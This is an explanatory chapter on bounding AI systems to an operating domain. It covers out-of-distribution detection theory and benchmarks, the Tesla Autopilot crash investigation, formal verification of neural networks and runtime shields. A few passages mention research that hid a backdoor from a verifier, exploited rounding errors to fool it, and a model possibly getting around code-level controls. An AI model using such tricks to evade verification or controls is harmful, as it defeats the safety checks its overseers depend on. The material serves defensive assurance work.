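Out-of-distribution detection is meant to cover conditions that nobody listed. A detector scores how closely each input resembles the training data and raises an alarm if the score is too low. Some detectors use the classifier's confidence, while others measure how far the input is from the training examples in the network's learned feature space.

Those learned features are a weak point because a network learns only what it needs for its training task, which may not be enough to distinguish a new object from a familiar one. Dietterich reports an experiment in which a network learned six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then received images from the other four. Training had pulled the known classes away from the centre of the feature space. Most of the new images stayed near the centre, where a detector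 might catch them, but others landed among the known classes, where the learned features could not distinguish them from familiar images.

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a paper from 2022, asked when any learning method could succeed at this task. The method sees n familiar examples, S, and produces a detector A(S). Let R be a detector's average error in use, on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The task is learnable if some method satisfies

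E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n)

for every mixture under consideration. Here inf R(h) is the lowest error that the chosen family of detectors h allows, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

Fang and colleagues prove that the task is not learnable over all possible mixtures, unless the family of detectors is so limited that all of them accept the same inputs. The obstacle is overlap between inputs from inside and outside the domain. Suppose wet and dry floors look identical to the camera, and let α be the share of wet floors in use. A detector that accepts the image is wrong with probability α, and one that rejects it is wrong with probability 1 − α. The best choice depends on α, but the training data contains only dry floors, so no amount of it gives information about α. If the method accepts the image with probability p, its expected error is pα + (1 − p)(1 − α). When α is near 0, this is small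 only if p is near 1, and when α is near 1, only if p is near 0, so no single p keeps the error small for every α.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impractical even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Without overlap, and given a mild condition on how errors count, a neural-network detector can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, and a detector that accepted only images it had already seen would nearly always be right, given enough examples. In the worst case, however, it would need about as many examples as there are possible images, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images even at the size of the small greyscale image described earlier.

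Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when a clear distance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data may overlap with it, and detecting them may be impossible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend these results to AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a familiar input above an unfamiliar one. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

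Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relax the requirement that one learning rate hold for all cases, and several of the negative results become positive. But the amount of data needed may then vary from case to case, so developers making a safety claim may not know whether they have collected enough.

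### How well detectors perform

Researchers usually set the alarm threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. Recent results range from perfect to poor, depending mostly on how different the unfamiliar images are from the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector that compares images with text labels, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) tests one that measures how much an image would have to change for the classifier to label it differently.

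In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some of the photographs belong in none of these categories. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labelled "electric ray". Annotators examined 2,597 suspect images and kept the 655 they could confidently assign to a category outside the 1,000. Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers trained or adapted on ImageNet-1k.

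| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 0.00% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet-1k | Textures | 18.17% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet-200 | Average over four test sets | 33.55% | *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO, hand-checked images from other classes | 60.90% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
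| ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k | 64.4% (best of the eight classifiers) | Rozumnyi and colleagues |

The rows come from different detectors, so they are not a strict ranking. Averages can also mislead. The detector that averaged 33.55% accepted only 1.55% of unfamiliar images in one test set and 35.48% in another. But the overall pattern agrees with the theory. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar images on Fi-ImageNet-1k, including combinations that used models that match images with text.

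The 95% convention also makes the detectors look better than they would in use. At ten images a second, a detector that rejects 5% of familiar images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. To average one false alarm an hour, it could reject only one familiar image in 36,000, and a threshold that loose would accept more unfamiliar images.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would make mistakes when used to monitor the operating domain. It would flag a new colour of cardboard box, which is harmless, and could miss a thin film of water, which may leave the camera image looking normal. Out-of-distribution detection should therefore supplement direct measurement rather than replace it.

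### Tesla's Autopilot

The best-documented case of people using a system outside its stated conditions is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. Tesla's manuals limited Autosteer, the steering function, to fully attentive drivers on controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles at earlier accident scenes.

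NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. These crashes killed 14 people.
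- In 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on wet surfaces.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive for the range of situations in which it was available, and that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The stated operating conditions included an attentive driver, so a car with a distracted driver was outside them even on the right kind of highway. Some drivers may not have realized this, so some departures from the stated conditions may have been only partly deliberate.

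In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to those highways. When NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of the update. In October 2024 it also began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. That inquiry concerns undetected departures from the operating domain, since NHTSA is examining whether the system can detect and respond to poor visibility.

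The figure of 467 crashes is not adjusted for miles driven, so it does not show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving. The true number is probably higher, because Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The investigation is still strong evidence that stating the limits in a manual did not keep drivers within the domain, although in many cases the car could have detected from its own map and location data that it was on the wrong kind of road.

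### Does the system share the description?

Ryan and McDermid argue that an operating domain can fail even if it describes the world correctly and everyone stays within it. For older machines, designers choose parts that work within a certain range of conditions, such as temperature, and a simple sensor shows when the machine is outside that range. A human operator also understands the conditions much as the designers do and can act when something is wrong. A neural network, however, receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works well may not match any description that people would write. Fog may impair it less than it impairs a human driver, while a painting on a wall may cause errors. They show a picture of street art that a widely used object detector labelled as a bus.

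Ryan and McDermid also cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and lost track of her path each time. Any sensible description of city driving includes people crossing a road, so a more careful description would not have saved her. They think refining the description or adding training data fills a few gaps at best and can create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained network to find the conditions in which it works, and then protect against the gaps elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only for serious gaps with no better remedy, partly because each new version may have different gaps. They say they do not know how feasible this is.

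One reply is to base the safety claim on a conventional guard, so that the claim holds even if the network mistakes a wall for a bus. This works for the delivery vehicle and for an aircraft confined to a block of airspace, but less well for a car in a city, where the guard needs machine learning too.

Dietterich's reply is to improve the learning. Developers can deliberately collect examples from the whole domain and check how the network behaves between them. They can also start from models trained on very broad data. Such models may already have the features needed to recognize that something is new. The results on Fi-ImageNet-1k suggest that broad training is not yet enough, since the classifier with the best figure, 64.4%, was built on such a model.

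The objection is also weaker for some domains than for others. A small controller that receives only speed and distance works with the same quantities that the engineers used to define its domain, so its inputs and their description can differ little. The problem arises with conditions such as "pedestrian" or "wet road", which the network has to infer from raw sensor data.

### Can a general-purpose model have a domain?

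A model that accepts any text or image is among the hardest systems to describe in this way. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that assessing the safety of such models is intractable without a stated domain, because they have too many possible uses. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a generic vehicle. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, specifying the field of application, the people involved, the points where data enters and leaves the system, the groups that might suffer discrimination, and the assets at risk.

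Such a description helps assessors find hazards, but it is too loose for a proof. "Human health" is one of Khlaaf's fields of application, and no verifier could determine from that phrase which questions to a medical chatbot are inside the domain. Users can type anything, so limiting inputs would require a filter that recognizes medical questions, and that filter would face the same difficulties as any other detector.

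Researchers at the University of York who work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use) mostly agree that context matters, but differ on how much of safety depends on it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use, from "upstream" safety, which concerns dangers not tied to any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Defining a domain for a medical chatbot addresses only downstream safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a single, context-sensitive form of argument for both narrow and general-purpose systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) build on it in *What's Your Context*, but warn that general-purpose AI can exceed the context-specific bounds of established methods. The university's *New white paper*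 (2024) suggests that "guardrails", the popular term for controls on AI models, may be too simple an idea, and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls.

Limits on actions are more promising because they do not require classifying what users type. If a customer-service assistant can issue refunds only through a function that rejects any amount above $100, no single refund will exceed $100, whatever the customer writes and however the model responds. Developers can prove this about the function without analyzing the model. However, such limits do not cover what the assistant tells the customer, and bad medical or legal advice can do harm even when the assistant takes no action.

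## Proving a property inside the domain

Once developers have written down a domain, a verifier can search it for inputs that make the system misbehave. Corsi and colleagues give the standard form of this search. For a network N, let P(x) mean that the input x lies in the domain, and let Q(y) mean that the output y breaks the specification. The verifier has to determine whether

there is an x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)).

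Any such x is a counterexample. If none exists, the network meets the specification on the whole domain. For the delivery vehicle, P could be "the speed is between 9 and 10 m/s and the gap is less than 12 m", and Q could be "the network does not command braking".

Verifiers do this with exact solvers or with bound propagation, and a network small enough to check by hand shows how both work. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

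f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The domain is the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and the property to prove is f ≥ 0.3. The property holds because the formula simplifies to 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, which has a minimum of 0.5 on this square, at the corners (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Large networks can't be checked by simplifying the formula this way.

### Exact solvers

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables. It first ignores the ReLU rule that links them, then corrects violations of that rule one at a time. In the example, let p and q be the outputs of the two units. Any counterexample must have f < 0.3, which means p + q > 0.7.

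1. Without the ReLU rule, all that is known about p and q is that each lies between 0 and 0.5. The solver can therefore start with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and p = q = 0.4, which add up to 0.8.
2. This breaks the rule for the first unit, whose input is 0 and whose output should also be 0. Raising x₁ to 0.4 repairs it.
3. The input of the other unit is now −0.4, so q should be 0. But then p would have to exceed 0.7, and its maximum is 0.5.
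4. When repairs keep failing, the solver splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is on, x₁ is at least x₂, so q is 0 and p is at most 0.5. If it is off, p is 0 and q is at most 0.5. The sum never exceeds 0.7, so there is no counterexample.

The answer is exact. If the property had been f ≥ 0.6, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as (0.5, 0), where f is 0.5. The problem is NP-complete, and n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, but the repairs let Reluplex avoid many of the splits. Its successor Marabou, from 2019, works in much the same way, but also handles other functions made of straight pieces and can divide the domain among several processors.

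### Interval bounds and splitting

Bound propagation is faster but less precise. Its simplest form is the interval method described earlier, which gives these ranges for the example:

- x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
- After the ReLU, both values lie between 0 and 0.5.
- f therefore lies between 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

The lower bound of 0 is less than 0.3, so the check is inconclusive. The bound is loose because it allows both units to output 0.5 at once, which would require each input to be larger than the other. The method is sound because the range it computes always contains every true output, but it is incomplete because the range can also contain values that the network never produces. Interval bounds alone prove f ≥ 0.3 only on squares with sides up to 0.35, although the property is true for sides up to 0.7. Similar looseness may be why the interval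 bounds in Agarwal's experiment stopped at 49% of the safe region.

Cutting the square into four equal parts solves the problem:

| Part of the square | Range of x₁ − x₂ | Lower bound on f | True minimum of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs from 0 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both inputs from 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x₁ from 0.25 to 0.5, x₂ from 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
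| x₁ from 0 to 0.25, x₂ from 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four bounds are above 0.3, which proves the property on the whole square.

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of every input gives 4 parts for two inputs and 32 for five, but about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph. For image networks, verifiers usually split units instead of inputs, assuming in one branch that a unit is on and in the other that it is off. They abandon a branch as soon as its bound proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, still has to examine 2ⁿ branches for n units in the worst case.

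### Linear bounds

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. A method called CROWN encloses each unit between straight lines instead of constants. If the input z of a unit lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.25, which joins the two ends of its graph. Substituting this line for both units gives

f ≥ 1 − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25] − [0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.25] = 0.5.

The inputs cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum without splitting. In larger networks the errors cancel only partly and grow from layer to layer, so verifiers still need to split.

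*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest of the field's annual contests, in which the organizers run all the tools on the same problems with the same time limits. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and adds branch and bound. Agarwal classes it as sound and fast but incomplete, which fits a single pass of bound propagation. With branch and bound, it can in principle settle any question about a ReLU network, though this takes exponential time in the worst case. The distinction between exact solvers and bound propagation has therefore largely disappeared in practice.

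The 2026 contest also gives an idea of how much splitting matters. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved the property in 544 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved it in 1,982. Hardware may explain part of the difference, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

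The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its original design stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

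Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Under one of them, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 contest, each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a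 counterexample in 47.

### Network and aircraft together

None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will not collide. A network that never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching could still advise a turn in the wrong direction. The same problem can arise with the delivery vehicle. A network can satisfy the property "brakes when the gap is below 9 m" and still crash the vehicle, which needs 11 m to stop from 10 m/s. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out more generally that analysing an AI component by itself can miss risks from its interaction with the rest of the system. They recommend analysing both the component and that interaction.

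In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analyzed the ACAS Xu networks together with a model of how the aircraft move. This closed-loop analysis accounted for how each piece of advice changes what the networks receive next. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and divided the possible positions, headings and speeds into cells. They started with the cells in which the aircraft collide and worked backwards, repeatedly finding the cells from which the networks' advice could lead to those already found. If this process had ended before reaching the start of an encounter, it would have proved that no collision was possible.

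It did not end in time, so Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without any rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice instantly, and another that flew in a straight line, all of which favoured the system. The result is therefore strong evidence against these networks, though they were an early prototype. It also shows that years of proofs about the networks alone had not settled whether the system avoided collisions.

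Verifiers can address this problem by including the world model in the property. The contest has 12 networks for control tasks, each combining a controller, a model of the controlled machine and a function that marks certain states as safe. The verifier has to prove that no state marked safe violates the limits, and that the controller never moves the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. This is the induction argument used earlier for the delivery vehicle, and it covers every state in the domain. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six.

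These proofs depend on the accuracy of the machine's model. Another set, of 80 properties, concerns the stability of a small drone. The set's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them. The two leading tools proved 68 of the properties and refuted the other 12, but the proofs apply to the approximation, and an error in it could invalidate them for the real drone.

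### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model networks with exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If a network adds 16,777,216 to an input of 1 and then subtracts it, the output is 0 instead of 1. A property proved for exact arithmetic can therefore be false for the program that runs.

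Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). A complete verifier had certified an image classifier as robust to small changes in certain images, but they found changes within the certified range that altered the classification. They also built a network that made an incomplete verifier give a wrong answer. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues used very large numbers to hide a backdoor, a deliberately planted fault, from a verifier that was supposed to be exact.

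Rounding also depends on the hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 the organizers fixed the software used to check counterexamples and required inputs to meet the stated limits exactly. They accept that results very close to a boundary still depend on the details of the computation.

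A wide margin helps protect a proof against rounding errors. The bound of 0.5 in the small example is 0.2 above the required 0.3, while rounding errors in such a network are around one in ten million. But a margin offers less protection if somebody has designed the network to amplify rounding errors, as Zombori and colleagues did. A more general remedy is to widen every bound enough to cover the rounding. The verifier PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

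Verifiers can also contain bugs, so a program can report a false proof even when the method it implements is sound. Each of the 50 problems in one set from the 2025 contest had a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof was wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs on this set, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18.

The contest's organizers eventually want every tool to output a proof that an independent program can check. Today, users usually have to trust the tool. Such proofs may become more important as AI systems write verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded error, but a clean record on test problems is weaker evidence than a checkable proof.

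### How large a network can be verified

In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues doubted that traditional verification methods would work on networks with millions or billions of neurons. Verifiers have since handled some networks of that size, but only for narrow properties. The table gives the best result by a single tool on several sets of contest problems.

| Problem set | Parameters | Property | Settled | Proved | Source |
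|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The machine stays within safe limits | 12 of 12 | 6 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is reasonable throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 | 139 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives small pixel changes | 125 of 200 | 125 | Kaulen and colleagues |
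| Indoor robot vision | 0.5–7.4 million | The label survives tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 | 93 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 178 of 200 | 139 | Ladner and colleagues |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 17 | Kaulen and colleagues |

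A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The best tool settled every problem for VGGNet16 but only 125 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply computed values together and use functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the transformer set excludes the easy problems.

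How much each proof covers is more important for an operating domain. The properties of the control and collision-avoidance networks cover whole ranges of speeds, distances and other physical quantities, but those of the large image networks cover only a small region around one chosen image. In the robot vision set, for example, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof does not cover the next image the robot sees, so even thousands of them would not show that the delivery vehicle recognizes people in a corridor.

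Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to lower its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network for the CIFAR-10 photographs that was trained to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. It labels 83.54% of the test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that the correct label survives such changes for 66.04%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network are 57.19% and 35.49%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on this task. Across six networks trained for verification, 5% of the checks still had no answer after 1,000 seconds each.

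### The distance to language models

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many as VGGNet16. The leading models of 2026 are probably larger. Corsi and colleagues judge that all existing verifiers fall far short of handling models of this scale. A language model also generates text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the next input, so a verifier would face the difficulties of repeated computation too.

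Even a much faster verifier would need a property to prove. "The label does not change" is easy to state for an image, but nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer. The closest the contest comes to language is a set of 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated several rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier has to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

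The leading tools settled all 1,080 problems, finding counterexamples in 662 of them. Some of these may not correspond to any real sentence, because a box contains many points that no wording produces. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proofs cover only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden units, not the language model that produces its input.

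In the robot system described earlier, Corsi and colleagues verify only the small network that chooses the final action. The large model sends this network a list of numbers, each forced to lie between −1 and 1. The property has to hold for every possible list, so a verified property holds even if the large model misreads an image or an instruction. This approach works because the safety requirements in their tests, such as keeping away from obstacles, depend on distances or positions that sensors measure directly. It would not work for a requirement that depends on understanding the image or the instruction.

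### Proving the code around a model

Conventional software is easier to verify than a neural network of similar size, because programmers write it in parts with known purposes and can prove facts about each part. Even so, the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

Language models can help write such proofs. A separate program can check each proof, so users do not have to trust the model's reasoning, but they still have to read exactly what the model proved. A sound checker rejects any proof of a false property, so a failed attempt may point to a bug.

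Proofs about software can also be limited to a restricted domain. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof would not cover larger inputs, and a program without memory errors can still compute the wrong results.

A proof about the ordinary code around a model can make an AI system safer, because that code often controls what the model is able to do, as with the refund limit described earlier. A memory error in the code might let an attacker, or the model itself, get around the controls, and a proof can rule out such errors. The proof does not establish how the model itself behaves or whether the controls forbid the right things.

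For the delivery vehicle, developers could prove that the simple braking code always sends its command at the calculated distance, whatever the driving network has learned. The proof would still rely on the measured gap and the assumed braking rate.

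## Runtime shields

The braking code in the delivery vehicle is a simple shield. The driving network can be as large and opaque as its developers like, because the proof covers only the few lines of code that override it.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's Simplex technique is the standard form of this arrangement. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, a simple but slow method, and also have a faster program that is too complex to verify. They can still use the fast program safely:

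1. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list, but a verified wrapper prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any.
2. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper goes through the list once to check that the items are in order.
3. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort does the job instead.

The result is correct even if the fast program is full of bugs. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

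Control systems are harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore allows any command, even a poor one, that would lead to a state from which the simple controller could still recover. For example, the delivery vehicle's network can choose any speed that would still leave the vehicle room to stop.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the 747. The 747's control laws had been in use for over 25 years, and engineers understood them well. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

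For such a design, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes a variant that adjusts each command just enough to keep the system safe instead of switching controllers.

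### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex design with the pilot as the complex controller. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, and disoriented pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions ranks third, the system waits until the last moment to act and leaves pilots free to fly low on purpose.

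In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests were representative, the failure rate is below about 0.2% per recovery, with 95% confidence. Since the system entered service in late 2014, Lockheed Martin has counted 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. This count comes from the developer and leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Some individual cases are still convincing, such as one Shapiro describes in which a student lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft recovered by itself less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

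A crash in South Korea in May 2023 shows how a shield can fail together with the system it protects. Shortly after take-off, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the navigation system and the shield, Auto GCAS, both failed within 30 seconds. The same power failure misled the pilot. The U.S. Air Force's accident report describes how the pilot, flying in cloud with a false horizon on the instruments, became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet.

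### Computing a shield as a game

For the delivery vehicle, a formula gives the point at which the shield must act. Most systems have no such formula, but a computer can work out when the shield must act if there are finitely many states. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the system chooses its actions and the environment chooses everything else. The system loses if it reaches an unsafe state.

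The computer starts with the set of all safe states, W₀. It then deletes every state from which no action is certain to keep the system in the set, and repeats this with the states that remain:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s in Wᵢ : some action leads from s to a state in Wᵢ, whatever the environment does}.

The process ends when a round deletes nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system inside it.

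For example, a robot might be in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5 and a staircase beyond cell 5. At each step, the robot chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 2, which may differ from its previous speed by at most one, and moves forward by that many cells. There are 18 combinations of cell and speed.

- In cell 5 at speed 2, the robot can slow only to speed 1, which takes it over the edge. The computer deletes this state.
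- In cell 5 at speed 1, it can stop, so this state stays.
- In cell 4 at speed 2, it can slow to speed 1, reach cell 5 and then stop, so this state stays too.

The second round deletes no states, because every remaining state still has a safe action. The shield therefore blocks speed 2 in cell 3, because the robot would arrive in cell 5 too fast to stop. The robot may still enter cell 5 at speed 1. A rule that only checked whether the next cell was inside the corridor would allow the faster move, and the robot would go over the edge one step later.

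With a top speed of 3, the computer needs another round. The first round deletes cell 5 at speeds 2 and 3, and cell 4 at speed 3. It keeps cell 3 at speed 3, because the robot could slow to speed 2 and land in cell 5. The second round deletes cell 3 at speed 3, because the first round deleted cell 5 at speed 2.

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Suppose the top speed is 2 again, but the floor is slippery and a moving robot may slide one extra cell. Cell 4 at speed 2 is now unsafe too, because the robot might reach cell 6 even if it slows to speed 1. The shield then allows speed 2 only from cell 0, even if the robot never slides.

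Alshiekh and colleagues give an example with a timing rule. A water tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres a second flow in when its valve is open. The tank must never overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, raising the level from 93 to 99.

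The shield provably prevents every violation as long as the environment behaves in a way the shield's model allows. It also provably interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation that no later action would prevent.

Developers can place a shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. The second arrangement also works for an agent already trained without a shield. If developers use it during training, they must decide how to reward an action that the shield replaced. They can penalize the agent, which discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that they stop, or give it the reward that the replacement earned, which does not discourage unsafe proposals at all. Either way, the agent may still propose unsafe actions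 after training, so the shield has to stay on.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in a grid world, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game Pac-Man. Shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) reports that shields can improve performance when staying safe also helps with the task. This is plausible for games in which a fatal mistake ends the attempt, but a shield could slow an agent down if the fastest route passes close to danger.

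### Larger and continuous systems

A shield computed in advance must cover every state that the system can reach. Könighofer and colleagues note that for large environments this takes a long time and produces an enormous table. An alternative is to analyze only the next few steps while the system runs. But nobody can guarantee how long each analysis will take, so this suits systems that can safely wait for an answer, unlike a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s.

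In some environments, no action is completely safe. A probabilistic shield for such an environment blocks any action that leaves the agent's probability of staying safe below a chosen threshold. Researchers have built these shields for 31 Atari games. The shields look a limited number of steps ahead, and the resulting agents were the safest for those games at the time of the survey.

When positions and speeds vary continuously, no algorithm can compute the least restrictive shield in general. Researchers therefore accept shields that also block some safe actions. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, give an example for a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors. From its tilt η and rotation rate ω, the shield computes a safe command

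k = −0.48η − 1.29ω.

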